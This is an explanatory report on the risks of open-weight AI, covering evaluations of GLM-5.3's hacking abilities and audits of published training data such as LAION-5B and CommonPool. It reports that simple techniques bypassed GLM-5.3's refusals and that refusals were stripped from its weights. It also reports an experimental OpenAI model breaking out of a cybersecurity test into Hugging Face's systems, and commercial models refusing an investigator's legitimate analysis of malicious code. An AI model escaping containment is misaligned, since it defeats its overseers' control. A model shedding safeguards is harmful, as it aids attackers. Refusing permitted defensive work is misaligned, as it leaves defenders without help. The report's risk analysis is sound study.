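The Chinese company Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, flaws in software that an attacker can use. The company considered the model so capable at this that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments.

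After the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, Anthropic compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had announced about five months earlier and offered only to trusted defenders (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). In one test, ExploitBench, the models had to produce exploits, or working attacks, for vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In 410 attempts each, GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

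These rates are 12.2% and 13.7%, a difference of about 1.5 percentage points. To see whether that means anything, suppose both models have the same true success rate, estimated from all the attempts together as p = 106/820, or 12.9%. The standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance, is then:

√(p(1 − p) × (1/410 + 1/410)) ≈ 2.3 percentage points

The observed difference is smaller than one standard error. The results are compatible with GLM-5.3 being about 6 points worse than Mythos Preview or about 3 points better. This calculation treats every attempt as independent. If many were repeated attempts on a few vulnerabilities, the results are an even less certain guide to performance on new ones.

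Another test, built by Anthropic, measured whether a model could take full control of a program. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 of 100 tasks and its predecessor, GLM-5.2, in none. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives 6% for Mythos and zero for two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 were equally good and four successes fell at random among their 200 attempts, all four would go to GLM-5.3 about 6% of the time. With so few successes, the result suggests a jump in ability but isn't strong evidence by itself.

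The demonstrations with human researchers are harder to score and more worrying. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read any file on a computer that visited a malicious page. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an attack from two already public flaws. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of model work, and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

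### How well the safeguards held

Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic's researchers didn't run the code that GLM-5.3 wrote in these tests, so the figures measure how often the model complied, not how often an attack would have worked. Tom's Hardware reports that the original GLM-5.3 refuses direct harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models do.

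The researchers also removed the refusals from the weights. IlSoftware.it reports that this took about 2,200 hours of graphics-processor time and $4,400 worth of tokens. These appear to be separate costs, so the total was probably more than $4,400. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need only about 600 processor hours, which would come to $1,800 at an assumed rate of $3 an hour. Afterwards the model refused about 3% of harmful requests on one standard test and 2% on another, and it kept most of its other abilities. Tom's Hardware gives a higher refusal rate of 6%.

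Z.ai's two-week delay gave its partners time to look for flaws in their own software before the weights came out, which is useful. It also gave Z.ai time to strengthen the refusals, but they were still easy to bypass or remove. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary hold with the standing rules at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the companies' most capable hacking models.

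### Who checked Anthropic's claims

Anthropic and Z.ai both have a financial interest in the outcome. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Tom's Hardware notes that it was considering a stock-market listing while calling for regulation. KrASIA reports that Z.ai's shares rose more than 2,000% between their January listing and late June, as GLM-5.2 drew attention. Announcing that a model is too good at hacking to publish straight away can also be good advertising, although Z.ai's shares fell 3.6% on the day of the announcement.

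Z.ai's own scores were mixed. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. Anthropic got 12.2% for GLM-5.3 on a test of the same name, so the two companies must have run or scored it very differently. Z.ai's percentages therefore aren't comparable with Anthropic's, and a rough tie with Mythos Preview doesn't show a tie with Mythos 5.

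The most useful outside check came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models. On 17 September it called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking it had assessed. According to IlSoftware.it, the model solved 40.4% of tasks on one benchmark but only 9.4% and 7.7% on two others. CAISI sells no models, but it is part of a government competing with China over AI.

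The security company Irregular reached a similar ranking. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once, the company's best recorded result for an open-weight model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks.

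In separate tests of finding flaws in open-source programs, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 had often recalled the program's code from memory. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that recalled code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model may therefore be worse at finding flaws in unfamiliar software than its results suggest. This problem, called contamination, could affect tests of any model that has learned from public code.

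So Anthropic's main claim about GLM-5.3's abilities has reasonable support from people outside the company. Its claim that Claude withstood the same attacks is weaker evidence, because Anthropic was comparing its own product with a competitor's.

### What GLM-5.3 adds

Marginal risk is better measured by comparing the public model with what criminals could already get. The tie with Mythos Preview doesn't measure it, because criminals had no ordinary access to Mythos Preview, and a public model that matches it gives them something new.

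The threat is that people who couldn't otherwise write exploits, or could write only a few, will use GLM-5.3 to attack widely used software. Attackers already had jailbroken closed models and earlier open ones, and according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), researchers can find many of the same bugs as Mythos without it. But GLM-5.3 passed a few tasks in Anthropic's test of taking over a program, while GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had failed them all. For someone who already has a skilled team, the release mainly saves time and money. It probably adds more for someone without a team, who can now buy hours of competent work for very little.

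Existing defences reduce the danger. An attack built from known flaws works only on computers without the fixes, and AISI warns that its simulated networks lack the active defenders and security tools that a well-protected company would have. But publishing the weights removes the defences that depend on the developer.

Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and skill. Z.ai helped write that framework, so this is partly a developer's view of its own product. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they would fill four 80-gigabyte data-centre processors, compared with 35 for Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 is therefore too large for most home computers, but a criminal group that can rent a server could easily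 afford to run it. The $20.40 attack with the smaller version also suggests that cost won't keep many people out.

GLM-5.3 probably added a moderate amount of risk when it came out, and more than gpt-oss did a year earlier. The evidence isn't enough to quantify that risk, because it comes from tests in controlled environments and includes no counts of actual attacks.

### How far open models trail closed ones

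If open models always reach a given ability some months after closed ones, defenders with access to the closed models have that long to prepare. Several groups have estimated this delay in hacking ability.

AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones suited to a data analyst to ones that need ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6. AISI also used simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack without help. One of these, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this network as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on this result because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

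In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the American evaluators at CAISI also judged the model's hacking ability similar to Opus 4.6's. Estimates for GLM-5.3 differ more. CAISI put it about four months behind the US frontier, while the research organisation Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Who estimated it | Open-weight model | Months behind closed models on hacking |
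|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| CAISI, reported by IlSoftware.it | GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

CAISI and Epoch combine different tests into an index in different ways, so a disagreement of two or three months about the same model isn't surprising and doesn't prove that the gap is growing or shrinking. The best evidence of a trend comes from AISI, which used the same kind of test over time and measured gaps of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The open models may be closer than AISI measured, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

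Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. A long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can afford many attempts may do well with a less reliable model, so a less capable model isn't proportionally less dangerous.

### The case for publishing anyway

In July 2026, more than 70 companies signed a letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The signatories include Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to CBS News, and OpenAI, Meta and Hugging Face, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights*. The companies accepted that open-weight models have "real and distinct risks", but argued that attackers will use advanced AI in any case and that defenders need models of similar ability to detect, simulate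 and respond to attacks.

In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that when the company tried to investigate, commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code. CBS News says that the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable had misclassified the investigation as an attempted attack. Hugging Face then turned to a Chinese open-weight model, which did the analysis.

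This is a strong example for the letter's argument. The attacker was a closed model under its developer's control, and the safeguards on other closed models hindered the defender. A filter often can't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, because both need to understand the same code. Closed developers can offer approved defenders versions with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic does, but a company under attack may not have time to apply. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study offensive abilities find such access much harder to get than those who study defence.

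A company that runs an open model on its own machines can also keep its evidence private and adapt the model to its own systems. Nobody else can change or withdraw the model halfway through an investigation. Tse and colleagues list these among the benefits to defenders, along with less dependence on a few suppliers.

Some supporters of open weights doubt that restricting them can work. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that holding back American developers is unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models. Lawfare likewise calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments put less effort into safeguards and export bans and more into strengthening their own and companies' computer systems.

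Beyond security, Stoica questions whether a few companies should hold the most powerful AI systems. If a model is available only through its developer's servers, the developer decides who may use it and for what, and can change those rules later. Astral Codex Ten compares the choice between published and private weights to living as free yeomen, who farmed their own land, or as corporate serfs. Tse and colleagues also want people in poorer countries to be able to study and adapt advanced models, which they can't do if the developers are all abroad and keep the weights private.

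The marginal-risk procedure measures what publication adds to a threat, but not how much power a company gains by refusing to publish. Someone could accept every estimate of GLM-5.3's dangers and still think the world is better off with such models. The benefit is limited, though, because people with open weights can use a frontier model but, as Astral Codex Ten acknowledges, can't improve on it the way a large laboratory could. Some of the letter's signatories would also profit from wider publication, including Nvidia, which sells the processors people need to run models themselves.

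### Amodei's reply

Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Days after it came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply rejecting the idea that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. CBS News quotes him as writing that "it seems at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true". Anthropic says it supports open-weight models without dangerous capabilities. Astral Codex Ten calls this position ambiguous, because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

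Amodei's doubt is reasonable. Published weights help researchers study safeguards, including how to make refusals harder to remove. But the most dependable safeguards so far are the ones a company runs around its model, and publication rules those out. The companies behind the letter make a stronger argument when they say that open models help defenders find and repair flaws in other software.

OpenAI also remained worried after signing the letter. On 17 August, three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best available.

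### Is the lag long enough?

Delaying the spread of dangerous abilities could be worthwhile if defenders use the time, even though Stoica and Lawfare may be right that nobody can prevent it. For example, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave trusted defenders access through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai was due to publish the weights of GLM-5.3 less than five months after Anthropic's announcement.

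After a flaw is found, someone has to write the fix, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. A browser company can update most of its users within days, but hospitals and factories may run old equipment for years, so whether the lag is four months or seven makes little difference to them. Defenders also need access to models before the public gets them. A small company that has to wait for public models has no head start over attackers who wait for the same models.

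Astral Codex Ten is more hopeful about the lag, which it puts at about six months. It argues that if closed models were safe but open ones weren't, the closed ones would have six months to warn people and help them prepare. That argument assumes the gap stays about the same. AISI found that the gap had narrowed, and declined to predict whether open models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

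### Do small increments add up?

Developers can use marginal risk to justify each release in a series, even when the series as a whole adds a lot of risk. Suppose each new model makes attackers 10% more effective than the previous one. Each developer can truthfully describe its addition as small, but after ten releases attackers are 2.6 times as effective as before. The gpt-oss study compared the model partly with other open models, and GLM-5.3 has since raised that baseline. The next developer to match GLM-5.3 will be able to report truthfully that its model adds almost nothing. That is a fair way to judge whether one release matters, but judging a policy on publishing weights requires a baseline from a fixed date.

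Small improvements can also combine within one attack. An attack with ten steps, each of which succeeds 80% of the time, works about 11% of the time. If a model raises each step's success rate to 90%, the attack works about 35% of the time. Similarly, Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task limits most of the criminal economy, but that agents criminals run privately could help with many tasks at once. A test that measures only exploit writing would miss most of that help.

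Astral Codex Ten replies that governments are bad at preparing for disasters but react strongly after the first small one. On this view, AI will make terrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and governments will ban open weights as soon as an AI-assisted attack kills two people. Campaigning for a ban before then would use up political goodwill and fail. The post accepts one serious objection, that biological attacks are so rare and AI improves so fast that a large disaster might come without a small one first.

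The history of image generators is another reason for doubt. People have been using modified open models to make abuse material for years, yet companies were still publishing weights freely in 2026. Harm that is spread over many victims may never produce the single shock that this argument relies on. A ban after such a shock would also apply only to later releases, so the attackers and everyone else who had downloaded the model would still have it.

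## What do outsiders find when training data is published?

Stable Diffusion is one of the open-weight image generators that people have modified to make abuse material. Its training data came from a dataset that anyone could download, so a researcher at Stanford University could investigate whether the model had been trained on photographs of real abuse, which is very hard to determine from weights.

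### How Stanford searched LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.85 billion images on the web, published in 2022 by LAION, a German non-profit. Each entry gives an image's web address, caption, size and some automatic estimates, such as how likely the image is to be sexually explicit, but not the image itself. LAION took the addresses and captions from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used software to discard pairs where the caption didn't fit the image. People who want the images have to download them from the original websites, as LAION's *Questions, answered* explains.

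404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* traces the investigation to a tip from Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who had noticed a suspicious caption. Somebody had reported a similar entry to Hugging Face in August 2022 and, according to 404 Media, waited seven months for a reply. David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, found no known abuse images in the first sample he tested, but he began a more systematic search in September 2023.

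US law doesn't allow researchers to look at such images, even to confirm what they are. Thiel therefore relied on fingerprints, which are short codes computed from an image, and on organisations that may legally view the material. He described the method in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

1. He selected the entries that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be explicit.
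2. He sent their addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each image and compares its fingerprint with those of known abuse images.
3. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity, checked the matches and rejected any false ones.
4. He used the confirmed matches to find entries with similar content, and sent those to PhotoDNA too.
5. A classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, looked for abuse images that were not yet in any database. The Canadian centre checked the highest-scoring ones.
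6. He compared exact fingerprints already stored in the dataset with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the numbers for one part of the dataset. PhotoDNA first found 27 matches. The search for similar entries then produced 2,773 candidates, of which Thiel could still retrieve 1,954. Of those, 88 (about 4.5%) were also known abuse images, so the search was effective.

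Thiel examined more than 32 million entries, about 0.5% of the dataset, according to AI Incident Database's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). He found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, including repeated copies of some images.

The true number was probably higher. About 30% of the addresses Thiel checked no longer worked, and abuse images are especially likely to disappear from the web. Databases of known material are also incomplete. Thiel told Hendrix that his "gut feeling" was that the dataset contained two to five times as much as he had found.

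### What Re-LAION-5B removed

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its report. It couldn't just delete the links to abuse images and publish the rest, because anyone with an old copy could then compare the two versions and get a list of those links.

The replacement, Re-LAION-5B, came out in August 2024. LAION (2024) says it compared the dataset with more than 16 million fingerprints of known material, mostly from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. LAION could do this without opening any links because it had computed fingerprints for its own images in early 2023 as a defence against data poisoning. It found and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed. It also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported as possibly exposing children's private information.

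LAION deleted many other links along with the dangerous ones so that the deletions wouldn't reveal which links were dangerous. One version of Re-LAION-5B leaves out about 65 million entries that LAION's software had rated very likely to be explicit and whose captions contained suspicious words. The 2,236 dangerous links are about one in 29,000 of these deletions. A stricter version leaves out about 176 million entries. Both versions still have billions of entries, and researchers must state their affiliation to get access.

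LAION's search could have missed some of these links, so 2,236 is not the strict upper limit LAION calls it, and it does not refute claims that the dataset contained many thousands. LAION was looking for material its partners already knew about, and its exact fingerprints would miss a known image that someone had resized or saved again, unless the image's address was also on a list. Thiel's higher guess includes images that nobody had yet identified, so the two estimates are compatible, and neither establishes the full number.

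The audit also couldn't measure how much the images had changed the models. An image generator can learn about children from ordinary photographs and about sex from adult pornography, then combine the two. According to Thiel's report, as quoted by 404 Media, the abuse images probably had some influence, especially where the same image appeared repeatedly. Stability AI replied that it had trained its models on a filtered part of LAION-5B and tuned them further to reduce any remaining effects.

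### Why silence about closed models proves nothing

Thiel expected people to treat his findings as an argument against open models, but he could only make them because LAION had published its data. He suspects that other image generators have the same problem to varying degrees. Outsiders can't search a secret dataset for abuse images, so the lack of similar findings about closed models is no evidence that their data is clean.

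When a company keeps its training data secret, the public depends on the company to disclose what is in it. In 2025, Amazon reported hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse images from data it had collected for training, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026). Amazon says that it removed the images before training, and that many of the reports were false alarms because it deliberately set its scanner to flag too much. NCMEC complained that it couldn't act on the reports because they contained almost no information about where the images came from. Amazon replied that it didn't have that information.

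Google and OpenAI also found suspected material in their training data and reported it, though NCMEC says companies other than Amazon sent very few reports. Anthropic said it had not reported any from its training data. These statements can't show whose data was cleanest, because the companies may have scanned different kinds of data with different thresholds. Even specialists had trouble interpreting the figures. One wrote in a Stanford CIS post that, after seeing a count of about 380,000 Amazon reports, they could only speculate about what the company had found.

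Amazon's case also shows that a secret dataset can be checked more carefully than a public one. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION could have filtered out all the known images if it had worked with a child-safety organisation while building the dataset.

Publishing a dataset also doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it. NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images for training software to detect nudity, had been available for download since June 2019. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that it contained nearly 680 images that the centre knew or suspected showed abuse or other harmful material involving minors. By the time the centre published its analysis, more than 250 academic works had cited or used NudeNet or a classifier trained on it.

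### Personal data in CommonPool

DataComp CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B published in April 2023, has 12.8 billion images and captions from the web, again distributed as links. Its creators warned that it very probably contained sensitive information. They used software to find faces, which the standard download program blurs.

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) checked how well this had worked. In April 2025 they downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million entries, or 0.1% of the dataset. They used software to read any text inside the images, then searched this text and the captions for names, identity numbers and other personal details. The software made many mistakes, such as treating random digits as bank details, so the researchers reviewed the flagged items themselves and counted only those they could confirm.

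Hong and colleagues found credit cards, passports, driving licences, social security numbers and birth certificates. Some entries revealed children's names, faces or health conditions. Others paired a person's full name with their religion or sexual orientation. Hidden data in some image files showed exactly where the picture was taken. From the sample, the researchers estimate that the whole dataset contains at least 136,000 images of résumés belonging to people who can be found online.

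They also estimate that the face-detection software missed at least 100 million real faces. This is consistent with the dataset creators' own test, in which the software found only about 90% of faces. In a collection this large, that error rate exposes an enormous number of people. Users can also turn the blurring off.

The estimates for the whole dataset are scaled up from a random sample. If a 0.1% sample contains k items of some kind, the best estimate for the whole is 1,000 × k, with a standard error of about 1,000 × √k. So 100 items in the sample would suggest about 100,000 in the whole, give or take 10,000. This works well for things as common as faces and résumés, but badly for very rare ones. A random 0.1% sample of LAION-5B would have contained only about one of Stanford's 1,008 confirmed instances. Thiel needed a targeted search to find them, but that kind of search doesn't give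 a reliable estimate of the total.

Hong and colleagues regard their figures as minimums, partly because they searched for text in English and their tools miss less obvious personal details. They also couldn't see everything the creators had collected, because 21.4% of the links no longer worked. When a developer publishes only links, the data becomes harder to audit every year. A model trained in 2023 may have learned from images that an auditor can't download two years later.

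### Tracing an answer to the training text

When a language model's training data is public, outsiders can search it for exact words. Reading trillions of tokens for every search would take too long, so search tools build an index called a suffix array. It lists every position in the collection, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, like the words beginning with "inter" in a dictionary. A computer can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search. For 4.6 trillion tokens in a single index, this takes about 42 steps, because 2⁴² is roughly 4.4 trillion.

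Ai2 uses such an index in OLMoTrace, a tool that compares a model's answers with everything the model learned from, including its tuning data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, give the example of a model that wrote: "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair". OLMoTrace handles a sentence like this in several steps:

1. Starting at each word of the answer, it finds the longest run of words that also appears in the training data. It discards runs that lie inside longer ones, so "needle was built" drops out.
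2. It keeps the runs made of the rarest words, up to about one for every 20 tokens in the answer. An everyday phrase such as "it was one of the" would probably drop out here.
3. For each remaining run, it fetches up to ten training documents that contain it, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping runs and ranks the documents by how closely their vocabulary matches the whole conversation.

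This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer. In the Space Needle example, the user can open a matching document, read the sentence in context and often find the original web page. If the page is a joke or an advertisement, the user has good reason to check the claim elsewhere.

### Why a match doesn't prove a cause

Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents OLMoTrace finds as the cause of an answer, or even as support for it. Many other pages mention the Space Needle and the 1962 fair in different wording. The model may have learned the fact from those pages, and would perhaps have written the same sentence even without the matching documents in its training data.

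A match also doesn't show that an answer is true. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), OLMoTrace matches a biography of the singer Celine Dion in pieces. One match ends at "she won the 1988" and another begins with "Eurovision Song Contest". These pieces may come from different documents. A model could join two accurate fragments into a false sentence, and both fragments would still have matches.

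OLMoTrace can also miss the real source because it looks for exact words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code in which the researchers had renamed the variables. The code still worked the same way, but each new name broke up the matching text. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below another method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source.

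Other methods try to estimate influence directly, by calculating how much each training example pushed the weights towards a particular answer. Liu and colleagues say that the classic version needs too much computing power for trillions of tokens. Such methods are also difficult to test. *TRAK* (2023) describes a benchmark in which researchers fine-tune a model on a set of short texts and identify facts it gets right only afterwards. A method scores well if it finds the texts that state those facts. This is a better test than matching words, since the model demonstrably learned something from the added texts. But it relies on the assumption that the model learned each fact from the texts that state it, which may not always be true.

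The same kind of search can show that a test's questions were in the training data, but failing to find a question is only weak evidence that it was absent, because an exact search would miss a translated or reworded copy. Partial matches are harder to interpret. When an OLMo model solved a problem from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, Liu and colleagues found one step of its calculation, the number of ways to choose four things from ten, in the tuning data. That step could appear in thousands of exercises, so the match doesn't show that the model had seen the competition problem.

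### Changing the data and training again

The best way to test whether some training data caused a behaviour is to train the model again without that data. Researchers keep the code and the rest of the data the same, then compare the two models. To check that the difference isn't due to chance, they should repeat both runs with different random starting points. Outsiders need the original data and code to do this, and they have used the method to study what happens when developers leave out hazardous material.

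Comparing existing models takes less computing than training new ones, but it is less conclusive. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used published checkpoints to study the order in which models acquire abilities. Two of its models, Amber and Crystal, come from the same family, but Amber was trained mostly on ordinary language and Crystal on a mixture with much more code. The code may explain any differences in how they develop, but too much of their data differs to tell which part mattered.

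The main obstacle to retraining is cost. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per weight for each token:

calculations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model roughly the size of the smaller Olmo 3, with 7 billion weights and 6 trillion tokens, would take about 2.5 × 10²³ calculations. A data-centre processor doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second would need about 175,000 hours. At $3 an hour, one run would cost around $525,000, or about $2.4 million for the version with 32 billion weights. Few universities could pay for several such runs to answer one question.

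Ai2 offers a cheaper option for people with less computing power, a sample of 150 billion tokens from Olmo 3's main training data. By the same arithmetic, training the 7-billion-parameter model on this sample would cost about $13,000. Researchers can also start from a checkpoint and change only the data that comes after it, or repeat only the tuning. With all these shortcuts, a small or late change may have a different effect from the same change in a full training run. Casper and colleagues warn that developers may discover only at the end of a long run that they filtered the data badly.

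### What full publication looks like now

Ai2's release of Olmo 3 gives outsiders most of what these methods need. It includes the training text and the larger pools from which Ai2 selected it. The pool for the first stage alone contains 9 trillion tokens. Outsiders can study both what Ai2 used and what it left out, although Ai2 cleaned the pools before releasing them.

Outsiders can also download the model as it was after each stage of tuning. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists four versions of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, from the untuned model to the finished assistant. If the assistant refuses a question that the untuned model answers, researchers can find which stage introduced the refusal and then examine the data for that stage. Ai2's much smaller Olmicro models should make such experiments cheaper.

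Outsiders can miss a lot if a developer publishes the data from first training but keeps the tuning data private. Tuning data made up only about 0.03% of the text that OLMoTrace searched for the larger OLMo 2 model, but OLMoTrace found the AIME calculation there. Tuning also shapes refusals and political answers, which auditors often most want to explain. In other cases, the tuning data is public but the data from first training is not. Ai2 built one of its Tülu 3 models by tuning Meta's Llama 3.1, so even someone with all of Ai2's tuning data can't search the data Meta used to train Llama.

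The Common Pile, an eight-terabyte dataset published in 2025, addresses the copyright problem that took the original Pile offline by using only text that is in the public domain or under an open licence. Casper and colleagues list it among the projects that have usefully published their methods for selecting and filtering data. Open licences make it much easier to keep a dataset available for auditors, but they don't remove personal details or falsehoods, so someone still has to look for those.

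At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 26,000 years without a break to read the training data of the larger OLMo 2 model. So auditors have to rely on samples, which miss rare things, and on searches, which find only what somebody thought to look for.

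## What harm can published training data do?

Search tools that help auditors find problems in a public dataset also help someone looking for a stranger's passport. The creators of LAION-5B offered a tool for searching the dataset by text, and argued that people could use it to find their own pictures and ask for their removal. Hong and colleagues point out that people with worse motives could use it to collect information about others. The search website has closed, but anyone can still run the code.

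Besides exposing personal information, publishing training data can help attackers tamper with data that other developers will use. Some biological data could also help people train dangerous models. The publisher also risks being sued, because anyone who objects to the contents knows who released them.

### Personal data that outlasts its removal

The personal details in CommonPool, the image dataset that Hong and colleagues audited, were on the web before its creators collected them. The dataset gathers them in one place and makes them harder to remove. If someone deletes a photograph from a website, CommonPool's entry still has the caption and the web address, and a caption can give a person's full name and state of health. Hong and colleagues also traced a military document showing a person's US social security number to a social media account in that person's name. CommonPool linked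 to a copy on a different site, so deleting the original post would not have removed the document from the dataset.

To protect privacy, CommonPool includes the location of each face in its pictures so that the download program can blur it, but anyone can use the same locations to extract the faces.

Website owners have little control either. Of the links that failed when Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample in April 2025, 19% failed because the site refused permission. The dataset's creators had downloaded all of those images two years earlier, and other early users may still have them. Hugging Face had counted 2.2 million downloads of CommonPool and its subsets, half a million of them in October 2024. Some people probably downloaded the data more than once, but there must be many copies.

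People can ask to have their entries removed if they know about them. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that an opt-out registry can record what someone wants now, but can't show what happened to copies already circulating. When one person found their medical records through LAION-5B and asked for their removal, one of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible for removing them, since LAION hosted none.

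Withdrawing a whole dataset doesn't reliably stop people using it. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, followed two datasets that their creators took offline in April 2019 after criticism: MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of celebrity faces, and DukeMTMC, which held videos of people on Duke University's campus. They sampled about a fifth of the papers citing each dataset or its derivatives. In the sampled papers published in 2020, researchers had used MS-Celeb-1M or a derivative 54 times and DukeMTMC 73 times. If the sample was representative, the totals for that year were about 270 and 365 uses.

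Most of this use was through derivatives, meaning both cleaned, cropped or relabelled versions of the data and models trained on it. Peng and colleagues found that the original MS-Celeb-1M was still available from two archives. They also found five datasets that still contained its images and 20 code repositories with models trained on those images. They found no copy of the original DukeMTMC, but two derived datasets still contained its images.

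The datasets' creators hadn't made it clear that people should stop using them. Microsoft told a reporter that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking research ethics rules, but no explanation appeared in official channels. According to *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, a blog post by the same researchers, many of the later papers using DukeMTMC appeared at the field's most prestigious conferences. So the reviewers either didn't know about the withdrawal or didn't object to the dataset's continued use.

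Licences didn't help much either. Microsoft allowed MS-Celeb-1M to be used only for non-commercial research, but 18 of the 21 repositories that Peng and colleagues originally found offered their models under licences that permit commercial use. CommonPool's creators say they intend it for academic research, yet its licence lets people use the list of links commercially.

A similar, more recent case is NudeNet, a nudity dataset in which the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found abuse images. The centre reviewed 50 of the academic works that cited or used NudeNet. Thirteen had used the dataset, and 29 had used a classifier or model trained on it. The centre had the images it identified removed from Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data that had offered the dataset. That protects the victims from new downloads there, but it doesn't affect copies already downloaded or the classifier.

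Withdrawing a dataset can also hinder people who want to investigate it. Peng and colleagues quote Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, two critics of image datasets, who warn that researchers need to be able to study datasets that systems in everyday use depend on. A company with an old copy can keep using the data after an auditor who respects the withdrawal has lost access.

This is good evidence that published data persists, but it doesn't show how often people use the data to hurt someone. Peng and colleagues looked mainly at published research, which wouldn't record its use by a stalker or identity thief, and Hong and colleagues examined what CommonPool contains. Such harm can be serious for the person affected even if it is rare.

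### How publication can help someone poison a model

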